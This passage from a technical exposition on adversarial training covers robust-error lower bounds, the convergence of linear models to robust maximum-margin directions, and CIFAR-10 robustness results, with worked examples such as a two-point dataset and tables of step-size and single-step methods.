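García Trillos and García Trillos extended the calculation to other losses. The lowest robust error is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, but it can be far too low. For example, with four indistinguishable classes it is 0.75, while the lowest cross-entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39. They computed bounds for 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Including groups of three images as well as pairs raised the bounds, but only slightly at small budgets. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the bound rose in steps, because the distances between images cluster around a few values. The experiment didn't include trained networks, and the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

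### What a bound of zero means

A bound of zero means that some classifier is robust on all the training examples, which can happen no matter how much the classes overlap in the population.

Suppose we draw 5,000 examples of each label from the same standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The labels are pure noise, so every classifier has a population error of 50% even without an attack. Two random points are typically about 14 apart, and the closest of the 25 million pairs with opposite labels are roughly 9 apart. At $\ell_2$ budgets up to about 4.5, the sample therefore has no conflicts and its lowest robust error is zero.

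Bhagoji and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with two Gaussian classes that do differ. In 100 dimensions, the lowest robust error on the sample was still zero at budgets where the lowest robust error on the population was positive, and the gap grew with the dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each, so the zero bounds for that dataset are weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for the population of cats and horses.

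A positive bound is more informative. The best classifier for the population can also be applied to the sample, where its expected robust error is the same. The lowest robust error on a sample is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest on the population, although it may be higher in a particular sample by chance. More examples create more conflicts, and the computed bounds rose with the sample size.

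### Whether the sample optimum converges

For almost every budget $\epsilon$, the sample optimum tends to the population optimum as the number of examples grows. We can turn a large sample into the population by moving almost all of the mass by at most a small distance $\delta$. So, up to a small error, the sample optimum at $\epsilon$ lies between the population optima at $\epsilon-\delta$ and $\epsilon+\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, these two bounds converge to the population optimum at $\epsilon$, unless the population optimum jumps there. It never decreases as the budget grows, so it has at most countably many jumps.

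*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which a small change in the data makes the lowest robust error jump. Three equally likely classes are at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in the plane, and the adversary has an $\ell_1$ budget of 1. All three perturbation sets contain the origin, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If the third point moves to $(-1-\tfrac1n, 0)$, its perturbation set no longer touches the other two. Only the first two classes still conflict, so the lowest robust error falls to 1/3, however large $n$ is.

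The three points are exactly 2 apart in $\ell_1$ distance, so they only just conflict. At a budget of 1.01, a small enough shift would change nothing. Random sampling doesn't cause the jump either, since every sample from this distribution consists of copies of the same three points. The example rules out a general proof that uses only the closeness of two distributions, but it doesn't show that sample optima usually fail to converge. (Kim and Kwon also claim that every optimal classifier for the original points must give each label probability 1/3 at the origin. This is not so, because a constant classifier has the same robust error of 2/3.)

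To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the fixed budget with a penalty. The adversary may move an example any distance but incurs a penalty such as $(\text{distance}/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, and tries to maximise the classifier's error minus the average penalty. Moving an example by $\epsilon$ incurs a penalty of 1, which is the most the adversary can gain from the move. As $p$ grows, the penalty for shorter moves approaches zero, and the game approaches the usual one. Their theorems require a continuous, strictly convex penalty that grows faster than the distance, along with a technical condition on its shape, so they don't cover the ordinary attack within an $\epsilon$-ball.

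Let $R_n$ be the optimal value of this game on a random sample of $n$ examples. The first central limit theorem states that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R_n-\mathbb{E}R_n\big)\;\to\; N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}\,g(X,Y)\big),$$

where $(X,Y)$ is a random labelled example. The function $g$ is the optimal dual solution for the population, and it plays the role of the probabilities $q_v$ in the linear program. The sample optimum therefore fluctuates like an average of $n$ independent values of $g$.

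The theorem requires $g$ to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if both have densities and connected supports, and if the optimal attack leaves some of the data unpaired. If the attack pairs all the data, $g$ is not unique, because one can add a constant to it for one class and subtract the same constant for the other, which generally changes the variance. For three or more classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

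The theorem describes fluctuations around the expected sample optimum, which may be far from the population optimum. In the example with random labels, nearly every sample of that size would give a bound of zero for the usual attack at a budget of 3, while the population optimum is 50%. Getting almost the same bound on several samples is therefore no evidence that the bound is close to the population optimum.

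A second theorem centres the fluctuations on a population value, but it requires adding random noise to the inputs of both the sample and the population. The noise must have a sufficiently smooth density, such as a Gaussian. The tails of the data must not be too heavy, and $g$ must be unique for the noisy population. The limit then describes the optimum for noisy inputs, which can differ from the optimum for the original inputs.

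Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the classifier that is optimal for the sample does on the population than the best possible classifier, still with a penalty on perturbations instead of a fixed budget. If the data have a finite third moment, this expected excess risk is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d \geq 3$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many examples. For CIFAR-10 images, even $10^{12}$ examples reduce the factor $n^{-1/d}$ only to 0.99. For bounded data that lie close to a lower-dimensional set, roughly the dimension of that set replaces $d$, so the guarantee could be much better for images if they have this structure.

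## Gradient descent on linearly separable data: convergence to the robust margin

When a training set has no conflicting examples, many classifiers can have zero robust error on it, so the result of training depends on the loss and the optimiser. Researchers call this preference for some solutions over others the implicit bias of training. For linear models trained with gradient descent, we know exactly which classifier this bias favours.

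### The attack as a penalty inside the loss

Take a linear model that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and no intercept. As in the Gaussian case, the worst attack lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, which is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The adversarial logistic loss on $n$ examples is therefore

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ln\!\big(1+\exp(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\epsilon\|w\|_1)\big).$$

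This formula solves the inner maximisation exactly, so a weak attack can't distort training. The loss is convex in $w$. The $\ell_1$ penalty is inside each logarithm, so its influence fades once the model classifies the attacked examples confidently. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty, added to the total loss, would keep the weights from growing too large.

### Why only the direction can converge

Suppose the dataset is robustly linearly separable, meaning that some $w$ satisfies $y_i\,w\cdot x_i > \epsilon\|w\|_1$ for all $i$. Scaling up this $w$ makes every exponent very negative and brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but no finite $w$ makes it exactly zero. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss only by letting the weights grow without bound. The predictions depend only on the direction $w/\|w\|_2$, which can still converge.

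Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found the budget at which this behaviour ends. Their analysis uses the exponential loss, which has the same tail as the logistic loss. The critical budget is the $\ell_\infty$ margin of the data,

$$\gamma_\infty = \max_{\|w\|_1=1}\min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i,$$

below which some linear classifier is robust on the whole training set. Above it, the loss has a unique finite minimiser, and training is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit $\ell_1$ penalty.

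### The robust maximum-margin direction

For budgets below $\gamma_\infty$, Li and colleagues proved that the weights converge in direction to

$$u_\epsilon = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

The direction $u_\epsilon$ maximises the robust margin, so it is the ordinary maximum-margin direction for the training points together with all their allowed perturbations. Analogous theorems hold for other attack norms, with the dual norm in place of $\|w\|_1$.

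The gradient shows why this direction wins. With step size $\beta$, each update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t+\beta\sum_i\lambda_i\big(y_ix_i-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t)\big),\qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(y_i\,w_t\cdot x_i-\epsilon\|w_t\|_1)}.$$

Late in training, $\lambda_i$ decreases exponentially as example $i$'s score under attack increases. The examples with the lowest scores under attack therefore contribute almost all of the gradient, and the weights become a positive combination of these few attacked examples. This is the optimality condition for a maximum-margin classifier with these attacked examples as its support vectors.

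Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use a dataset small enough to follow by hand. It has two points, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both with label 1. (Without an intercept, a point $x$ with label 1 is equivalent to $-x$ with label $-1$, so the shared label doesn't make the problem trivial.)

The direction $u_\epsilon$ points from the origin to the nearest point of the convex hull of all inputs the adversary can reach, each multiplied by its label. Without an adversary, the nearest point is $(1/2, 1/4)$, so the direction of standard training tends to $(2,1)/\sqrt5$. With $\epsilon = 1/4$, the adversary can move this point to $(1/4, 0)$, and the direction of adversarial training tends to $(1,0)$.

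| Budget $\epsilon$ | Limit of adversarial training | Its clean margin | Its robust margin | Robust margin of the standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.894, 0.447)$ | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | $(0.936, 0.351)$ | 0.556 | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| 0.25 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| 0.45 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.500 | 0.050 | $-0.045$ |

The robust margins of the standard and adversarially trained classifiers differ little until the budget approaches 0.417, where the standard classifier starts to fail under attack. Adversarial training keeps both points robust up to a budget of 0.5. The budget shrinks both coordinates of the nearest point by $\epsilon$, so the smaller one reaches zero first. The mean of a Gaussian class shrinks in the same way, and the two formulas coincide when there is a single training example.

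Under $\ell_2$ attacks the direction would not change. The penalty is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the same for every $w$ of length 1, so the standard maximum-margin classifier already has the largest robust margin.

### Any constant step size, but a very slow limit

According to Feng and Paudice, the theorem of Li and colleagues requires step sizes that can be exponentially small in $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension. They removed this restriction for logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Starting from zero, gradient descent with any constant step size $\beta$ satisfies

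$$\left\|\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|_2}-u_\epsilon\right\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}\right),$$

whereas the earlier bound was of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

The proof compares $w_t$ with a reference point. By convexity, one step changes the squared distance to this point by at most $2\beta$ times the difference between the reference loss and the current loss, plus the squared length of the step. The steps shrink fast enough that their squared lengths have a finite sum, which limits the total overshoot even when $\beta$ is large. A reference point that moves along $u_\epsilon$ gives the older rate, and adding a suitable component orthogonal to $u_\epsilon$ gives the better one. The constants in the proof grow exponentially with $\beta^2$, so the theorem doesn't imply that a huge step size is sensible.

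The two-point dataset with $\epsilon = 1/4$ attains this rate. After the first step both weights are positive, so the adversary always moves the points to $(1/4,0)$ and $(1/4,1/4)$.

1. Both attacked points push $w_1$ up. The push is proportional to about $e^{-w_1/4}$, so $e^{w_1/4}$ grows in proportion to $t$ and $w_1\approx 4\ln t$.
2. Only the second attacked point affects $w_2$, and its push is proportional to about $e^{-(w_1+w_2)/4}$. Since $e^{-w_1/4}$ is of order $1/t$, $e^{w_2/4}$ grows like the sum of $1/t$, which is about $\ln t$. This gives $w_2\approx 4\ln\ln t$.
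3. The limit is $(1,0)$, so the directional error is about $w_2/w_1\approx\ln\ln t/\ln t$.

Based on these leading terms, the error is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. For comparison, the standard direction is 0.46 away from $(1,0)$.

The extra factor $\ln\ln t$ arises because the budget happens to equal the second coordinate of the first point. At a budget of 0.2 or 0.3, the component perpendicular to $u_\epsilon$ stays bounded and the error falls as $1/\ln t$. This is still so slow that, in practice, training may stop while the model is far from its limiting direction.

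### A loss that can keep rising

For a fixed robustly separable dataset, the adversarial loss falls roughly as $1/t$. Feng and Paudice recount that Wu and colleagues proved a stronger result for clean separable data in 2024. With a large step size, the loss may oscillate at first, but after some point it never rises again. A step size proportional to the number of steps $T$ gives a loss of order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

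Neither property carries over to $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. For every budget $\epsilon$ below 2 and every $T > 64/\epsilon$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps exceeds a constant that depends only on $\epsilon$, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss also rises infinitely often.

The dataset consists of a single example with label 1,

$$x = (2,\,1/q,\,\dots,\,1/q),\qquad q = 4T^2,$$

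with $q^2$ small coordinates. Each of these is smaller than the budget, so its weight should be zero. When such a weight is positive, the attack makes the gradient push it down, and when it is negative, the gradient pushes it up. A fixed step size overshoots zero each time, and the weight oscillates. Every nonzero weight lowers the attacked score by nearly $\epsilon|w_j|$. With a large step size, the small coordinates together lower the score by at least $\beta\epsilon T^2/2$, while the large coordinate raises it by at most $4\beta T$. With a small step size, the weight on the large coordinate grows too little in $T$ steps.

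The theorem rules out a rate that holds for all robustly separable datasets, but its smallest example has about 19 million coordinates, because $T$ has to exceed 32. The guaranteed loss is also small. For $\epsilon = 1$, the constant in the proof is at most 0.0052, while the loss at zero weights is 0.69. The direction still converges to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ on each of these datasets, so training can succeed even if the loss rises along the way.

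### When adversarial examples speed up training

Adversarial training under $\ell_2$ attacks has the same limit as standard training but can approach it much faster. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how many steps training takes to reach an $\ell_2$ margin equal to the budget $\epsilon$ on data with maximum margin $\gamma > \epsilon$. Gradient descent on adversarial examples reaches this margin in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, and a stochastic version that attacks one example at a time has a similar guarantee.

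Their simplest case is an adversarial version of the perceptron, which updates only when the current example isn't robust. If inputs have length at most 1, each update increases the component of $w$ along the best direction by at least $\gamma-\epsilon$ and increases $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$. After $k$ updates,

$$k(\gamma-\epsilon)\;\le\;\|w\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt k\,(1+\epsilon),$$

so there can be at most $\big((1+\epsilon)/(\gamma-\epsilon)\big)^2$ updates. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, that is nine.

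Standard gradient descent can take exponentially long. Charles and colleagues use the single example $(1,0)$ with label 1 and start from $w = (0,b)$. The gradient never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like $\ln t$, so reaching margin $\epsilon$ takes about $\exp\!\big(b\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\big)$ steps. For $b = 5$ and a step size of 1, that is about 30,000 steps for a margin of 0.9 and more than $10^{15}$ for 0.99. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.9 reaches a margin of 0.9 in seven steps from the same start, because the attack term shrinks the useless second weight. (The theorem in the paper has $b/(1-\epsilon)$ in the exponent, which is too large. For $b = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$ it rules out reaching the margin within seven steps, but gradient descent gets there in two.)

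Adversarial examples help less with some other update rules. Suppose that in each round we add adversarial examples to the training set and then pick any linear classifier that fits everything collected so far. Charles and colleagues prove that this can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, because many poor classifiers may fit all the collected examples.

Li and colleagues show that adversarial training can also speed up convergence in direction. If the budget is below $\gamma$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, the directional error after $T$ steps is roughly $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for standard training. Choosing this budget requires knowing both $\gamma$ and $T$ in advance. At a fixed budget, the weights still grow logarithmically, but faster than in standard training by a factor of about $\gamma/(\gamma-\epsilon)$. The clean loss then falls roughly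 as $t^{-\gamma/(\gamma-\epsilon)}$, which is $t^{-20}$ at the budget of $0.95\gamma$ in their experiment with four points in the plane. When they trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s, adversarial training again reduced the clean training loss faster, though the advantage was smaller for wider networks.

A different step-size rule removes the logarithms. The gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero, so gradient descent with a constant step size makes less and less progress. Normalised gradient descent compensates by dividing the step by the current size of the gradient or loss. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed such methods for the exponential loss in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, treating training as a game with one extra player for each example's perturbation.

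| Method, for $\ell_s$ attacks | Shortfall from the maximum robust margin after $T$ steps |
|---|---|
| Normalised gradient descent, $1 < s \le 2$ | $O(\log n/T)$ |
| With Nesterov-style acceleration, $1 < s \le 2$ | $O(\log n/T^2)$ |
| With Nesterov-style acceleration, $2 < s < \infty$ | $O(\log n/T)$ |

The fastest of these rates match the best rates for clean data, so adversarial training isn't inherently slower on this problem. The error in the direction itself is typically on the order of the square root of these rates. The analysis doesn't cover $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

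### When the optimiser and the attack use different norms

The $\ell_2$ norm in the definition of $u_\epsilon$ comes from gradient descent, which takes the best step of a given Euclidean length. Other optimisers measure steps differently. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Gunasekar and co-authors that steepest descent in any norm, on clean separable data, maximises the margin relative to that norm of the weights. On the two-point dataset this gives three different classifiers, with no adversary in training:

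| Optimiser | Norm of the weights | Limiting direction | Smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent (changes the weight with the steepest gradient) | $\ell_1$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(2,1)$ | 0.417 |
| Sign descent (changes every weight equally) | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1,1)$ | 0.375 |

Coordinate descent on clean data finds the classifier that gradient descent finds only with an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, because coordinate descent maximises the margin normalised by the $\ell_1$ norm, which is dual to the attack. Dividing the robust margin by $\|w\|_1$ gives the normalised clean margin minus the attack budget $\epsilon$, a constant, so the same direction maximises both. When the norms don't match, the best direction depends on $\epsilon$, and gradient descent trades Euclidean margin against $\ell_\infty$ robustness. As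 $\epsilon$ rises to $\gamma_\infty$, the $\ell_\infty$ margin of its limit approaches the largest possible value. On the two-point dataset, where $\gamma_\infty = 0.5$, it reaches that value at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

A larger margin on the training points doesn't guarantee a lower robust error on new data. If the label depends on many weak coordinates, the sparse solution that coordinate descent favours may be a poor choice. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and co-authors, 2024) examines how implicit bias affects robustness on new data and analyses the training dynamics using gradient flow.

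### From linear models to deep networks

Part of the argument carries over to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without intercepts. Multiplying all the weights of an $L$-layer network of this kind by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a^L$. Once the network is robust on every training example, scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero, so again no finite minimiser exists. The scaling doesn't change which perturbations are worst. The natural counterpart of the robust margin is

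$$\min_i\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{y_i f_\theta(x_i+\delta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

In 2025, Lyu and Zhu used a generalised margin to study adversarial training with small step sizes. A deep network's margin can have many local maxima, so training that increases the margin may end far from the global maximum.

For deep networks trained with large step sizes, Feng and Paudice report experiments but do not prove convergence. They tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size $\beta$ diverges if the curvature exceeds $2/\beta$. In standard training of deep networks, the sharpness typically rises to about this value and then stays near it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

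The experiments used full-batch gradient descent with a squared-error loss on CIFAR-10 for four architectures, including a residual network and a vision transformer. Under adversarial training with either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks, the sharpness first rose as usual, but then oscillated with a downward trend to well below $2/\beta$. Small random perturbations at each step gave the standard pattern, so the effect isn't simply due to the data changing during training. In a model with two weights, Feng and Paudice prove that the final sharpness is of order $\beta+\epsilon^2$ with an adversary and close to $2/\beta$ without one.

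The curvature in the network experiments was computed with the adversarial examples held fixed, which leaves out how the attack changes with the weights. In the linear model, that change produces the kinks in $\|w\|_1$ that make the loss rise infinitely often. Low measured sharpness is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training is stable.

### Why the maximum-margin direction ignores density

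The robust maximum-margin direction depends only on the support vectors. Duplicating any training example leaves it unchanged, and so does moving an example that is far from the boundary, as long as it stays far away. The robust Bayes classifier, by contrast, depends on how much probability lies near each part of the boundary.

Suppose the two points in the small dataset are the centres of two clusters, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, and 99% of the population belongs to the cluster at $(1/2,1/2)$. The training set has 99 examples at that centre and one at $(1/2,1/4)$, and the budget is $1/4$. Adversarial training by gradient descent tends to $(1,0)$, as before, which has a robust error of 0.62% on the population. The direction $(1,1)$ has a robust error of 0.06%, because it gives the common cluster a larger robust margin and the rare one a smaller margin.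 If the clusters are equally common, gradient descent still tends to $(1,0)$, which now has the lower robust error, at 0.62% compared with 1.9% for $(1,1)$.

If the population itself is robustly separable and its inputs are bounded, then with enough data the maximum-margin classifier has zero robust error and is one of the robust Bayes classifiers. If the classes overlap under attack, a large enough sample is not robustly separable. The loss then has a finite minimiser that depends on every example, and for Gaussian classes this minimiser approaches the robust Bayes direction.

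In high dimensions, it can take a lot of data before a training set stops being linearly separable. Any 3,072 linearly independent CIFAR-10 images are linearly separable, whatever their labels, although the margin may be too small to withstand an attack. A deep network can fit far more examples than a linear model, so it may be able to separate its whole training set. In that regime, continued training can raise its robust error on new images.

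## Deep networks on CIFAR-10: what training reaches in practice

Researchers usually compare adversarially trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 in each colour value. The best network classifies about 74% of the test images correctly under attack. Deep networks have no formula for the worst perturbation or for the limit of training, so most of what we know about the other 26% comes from experiments.

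### The best scores so far

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. For most entries that attack is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In April 2026 the top entry was still a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on real images and synthetic ones from a generative model, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The strongest newer results come from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report results for a transformer they trained and one that Wu and co-authors trained in 2025.

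| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | about 365 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 (Huang and colleagues, 2026) | about 86 million | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 (Wu and co-authors, 2025) | about 86 million | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |

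In the name of a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, the first number is the depth and the second is a width multiplier. The size in the first row is extrapolated from smaller networks of the same width. The 2026 transformer has the higher clean accuracy with about a quarter of the parameters, but its robust accuracy doesn't exceed the 2024 record.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a modification of the top network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. But RobustBench also lists 73.10% for the same model under an attack adapted to the modification, which is below the unmodified network's score. All these accuracies are upper bounds, because any attack can miss harmful perturbations. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluation added perturbations designed against the network it was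 built from.

Bunzel also compared the 98 robust models on this leaderboard with ordinary models. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, although more than half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure for the exact one was available. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65% on clean images, so the most robust models did not lose the most clean accuracy.

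### Projected gradient ascent

For an image $x$ with label $y$, each step of the inner search computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value. If no value may change by more than $\alpha$, the step that most increases a linear approximation of the loss moves every value by exactly $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The step therefore depends only on the sign of each slope. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to within 8/255 of the original and to the valid range.

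Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255. Four steps can move a pixel value from its original to the edge of the budget, and eight can move it from one edge to the other, so ten are enough to reverse a change that started in the wrong direction. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The loss isn't concave in the input, so the search may end at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many random points and found local maxima with very similar losses. More restarts would therefore have gained little, but worse perturbations may still exist that this kind of search rarely reaches. On heavily trained models the remaining error seems small, since Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy is typically about one point higher under a 40-step search than under AutoAttack.

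### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

After the search, training computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image as if the perturbation were fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which we can ignore this dependence.

Let $\Phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss on one example. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, and that $L$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. If the weights move in direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

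$$\Phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y),$$

where the maximum is over all perturbations $\delta^*$ that attain the worst loss. If there is only one, $\Phi$ is differentiable, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient at the perturbed image. Small shifts of the maximiser have no first-order effect on the maximum.

When several perturbations are equally bad, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the loss at another. Suppose there are two weights and two worst perturbations, with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. A step in the direction $(-1,-2)$ lowers the first loss at rate 5 but raises the second at rate 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. The direction $(-1,0)$ would lower both. Latorre and co-authors showed in 2023 that, when there are ties, the gradient at an exact maximiser may not give a descent direction, contrary to what Mądry and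 colleagues had claimed. Feng and Paudice found a loss that keeps rising in a linear example with ties of this kind, which occur because every perturbation of a coordinate does equal harm when its weight is zero.

The theorem also requires an exact maximum. Suppose the search finds a perturbation whose loss is $g$ below the maximum. If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation with curvature at least $\mu$, this perturbation lies within $\sqrt{2g/\mu}$ of the true maximiser, and a small $g$ means a small error in the training gradient. A network's loss generally isn't concave, so a perturbation with nearly the maximum loss can be far from the maximiser and have an unrelated gradient. Training then lowers the loss at the perturbation found, while the worst-case loss may rise.

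The condition on the derivatives is easier to meet than it was in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU, which has a kink. The main remaining gap between the theorem and practice is that the search is only approximate.

### When training uses only one step

The search that needs the least computation takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, to $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L$. This is exactly the worst perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes. For a deep network, it is a good attack only while the loss is close to linear across the whole perturbation set, and training can remove that near-linearity.

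In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter made each adversarial example by starting at a random point in the perturbation set and taking one step slightly longer than the set's radius. They trained an 18-layer network in six minutes to about 45% accuracy under a multi-step attack. Its accuracy on RobustBench is 43.21% under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a seven-step search.

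In some runs, accuracy under multi-step attacks fell to almost zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under the single-step attack stayed high. Wong and co-authors called this catastrophic overfitting, and they recommended checking a few training examples with a multi-step attack and stopping when the two accuracies diverge. The name is a little misleading, because accuracy also collapses on the training images. The network has learned weights for which the single step misses nearby perturbations that cause errors, so the training loss is low but no longer measures the worst case.

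Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger budgets. They attribute its benefit mainly to shorter perturbations, over which the loss is closer to linear. When a network collapses, its input gradients at an image and at a random point nearby suddenly stop pointing in similar directions. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

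$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. It prevented collapse up to a budget of 16/255, at the cost of extra gradient computations.

Later methods avoid most of this cost. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and doesn't clip the result. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates, which the sign step spreads over all of them. Its method, $\ell^p$-FGSM, replaces the sign step with a step suited to a softer norm and adds no noise. At a budget of 12/255, it compares four methods on a WideResNet-28-10:

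| Single-step method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| With random start | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 62.6% | 30.2% |
| $\ell^p$-FGSM | 71.1% | 32.1% |

The plain method has the highest clean accuracy but no robustness. A weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. At a budget of 8/255, $\ell^p$-FGSM keeps 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step attack but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

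Another remedy, AAER, penalises training examples on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.7% with N-FGSM, 22.9% with AAER added and 23.8% with a ten-step search. At 32/255, it fell to zero with N-FGSM but was 3.5% with AAER added and 4.1% with the ten-step search. So when training avoids the collapse, the extra steps add about one percentage point of robust accuracy at 8/255.

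### What the theorems for wide networks prove

For a linear model, the adversarial loss is convex and gradient descent finds its minimum. A deep network's loss isn't convex in the weights, but convergence theorems exist for very wide networks. Each weight in such a network has to change only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training.

Gao and co-authors proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial training brings the loss within any chosen distance of the lowest robust training loss available near the initial weights. Their theorem bounds the trained network's loss only at the perturbations that the training attack finds, so if the attack is weak, the theorem can hold for a network that isn't robust. They also proved that the lowest robust loss is close to zero, but only for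 networks with an unusual activation function and a width exponential in the input dimension, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang et al., 2020) reduced the required network width from exponential to polynomial in the dimension. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks and requires the perturbation sets of different training examples to stay a positive distance apart. The required width also grows as a power of the number of examples, and the exponent increases as this distance shrinks. With 50,000 training images, an exponent of 10 would mean a factor of about $10^{47}$, so the theorem doesn't cover any real image classifier.

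Both results concern robust loss on the training set. Under the separation condition, some classifier fits the training set robustly even if the labels are random, so proving that training finds one doesn't by itself imply anything about new images. Gao and co-authors also proved that robust fitting needs more capacity than ordinary fitting. A model class that can robustly fit any labelling of $n$ separated points in $d$ dimensions must have a VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) of order $nd$, compared with $n$ without the robustness requirement. This agrees with the observation that small networks fail at adversarial training when larger ones succeed.

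Transformers can fit their training sets and still differ widely in robust test accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained every model until its loss was below 0.01, then mapped robust test accuracy against the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio. Accuracy ranged from low to high across these settings.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that long adversarial training can raise robust test error considerably, whereas ordinary training rarely raises test error much, even when it continues long after the network fits its data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 passes through the data, dividing the learning rate by ten after passes 100 and 150. Robust test error under a ten-step attack reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly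 after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling.

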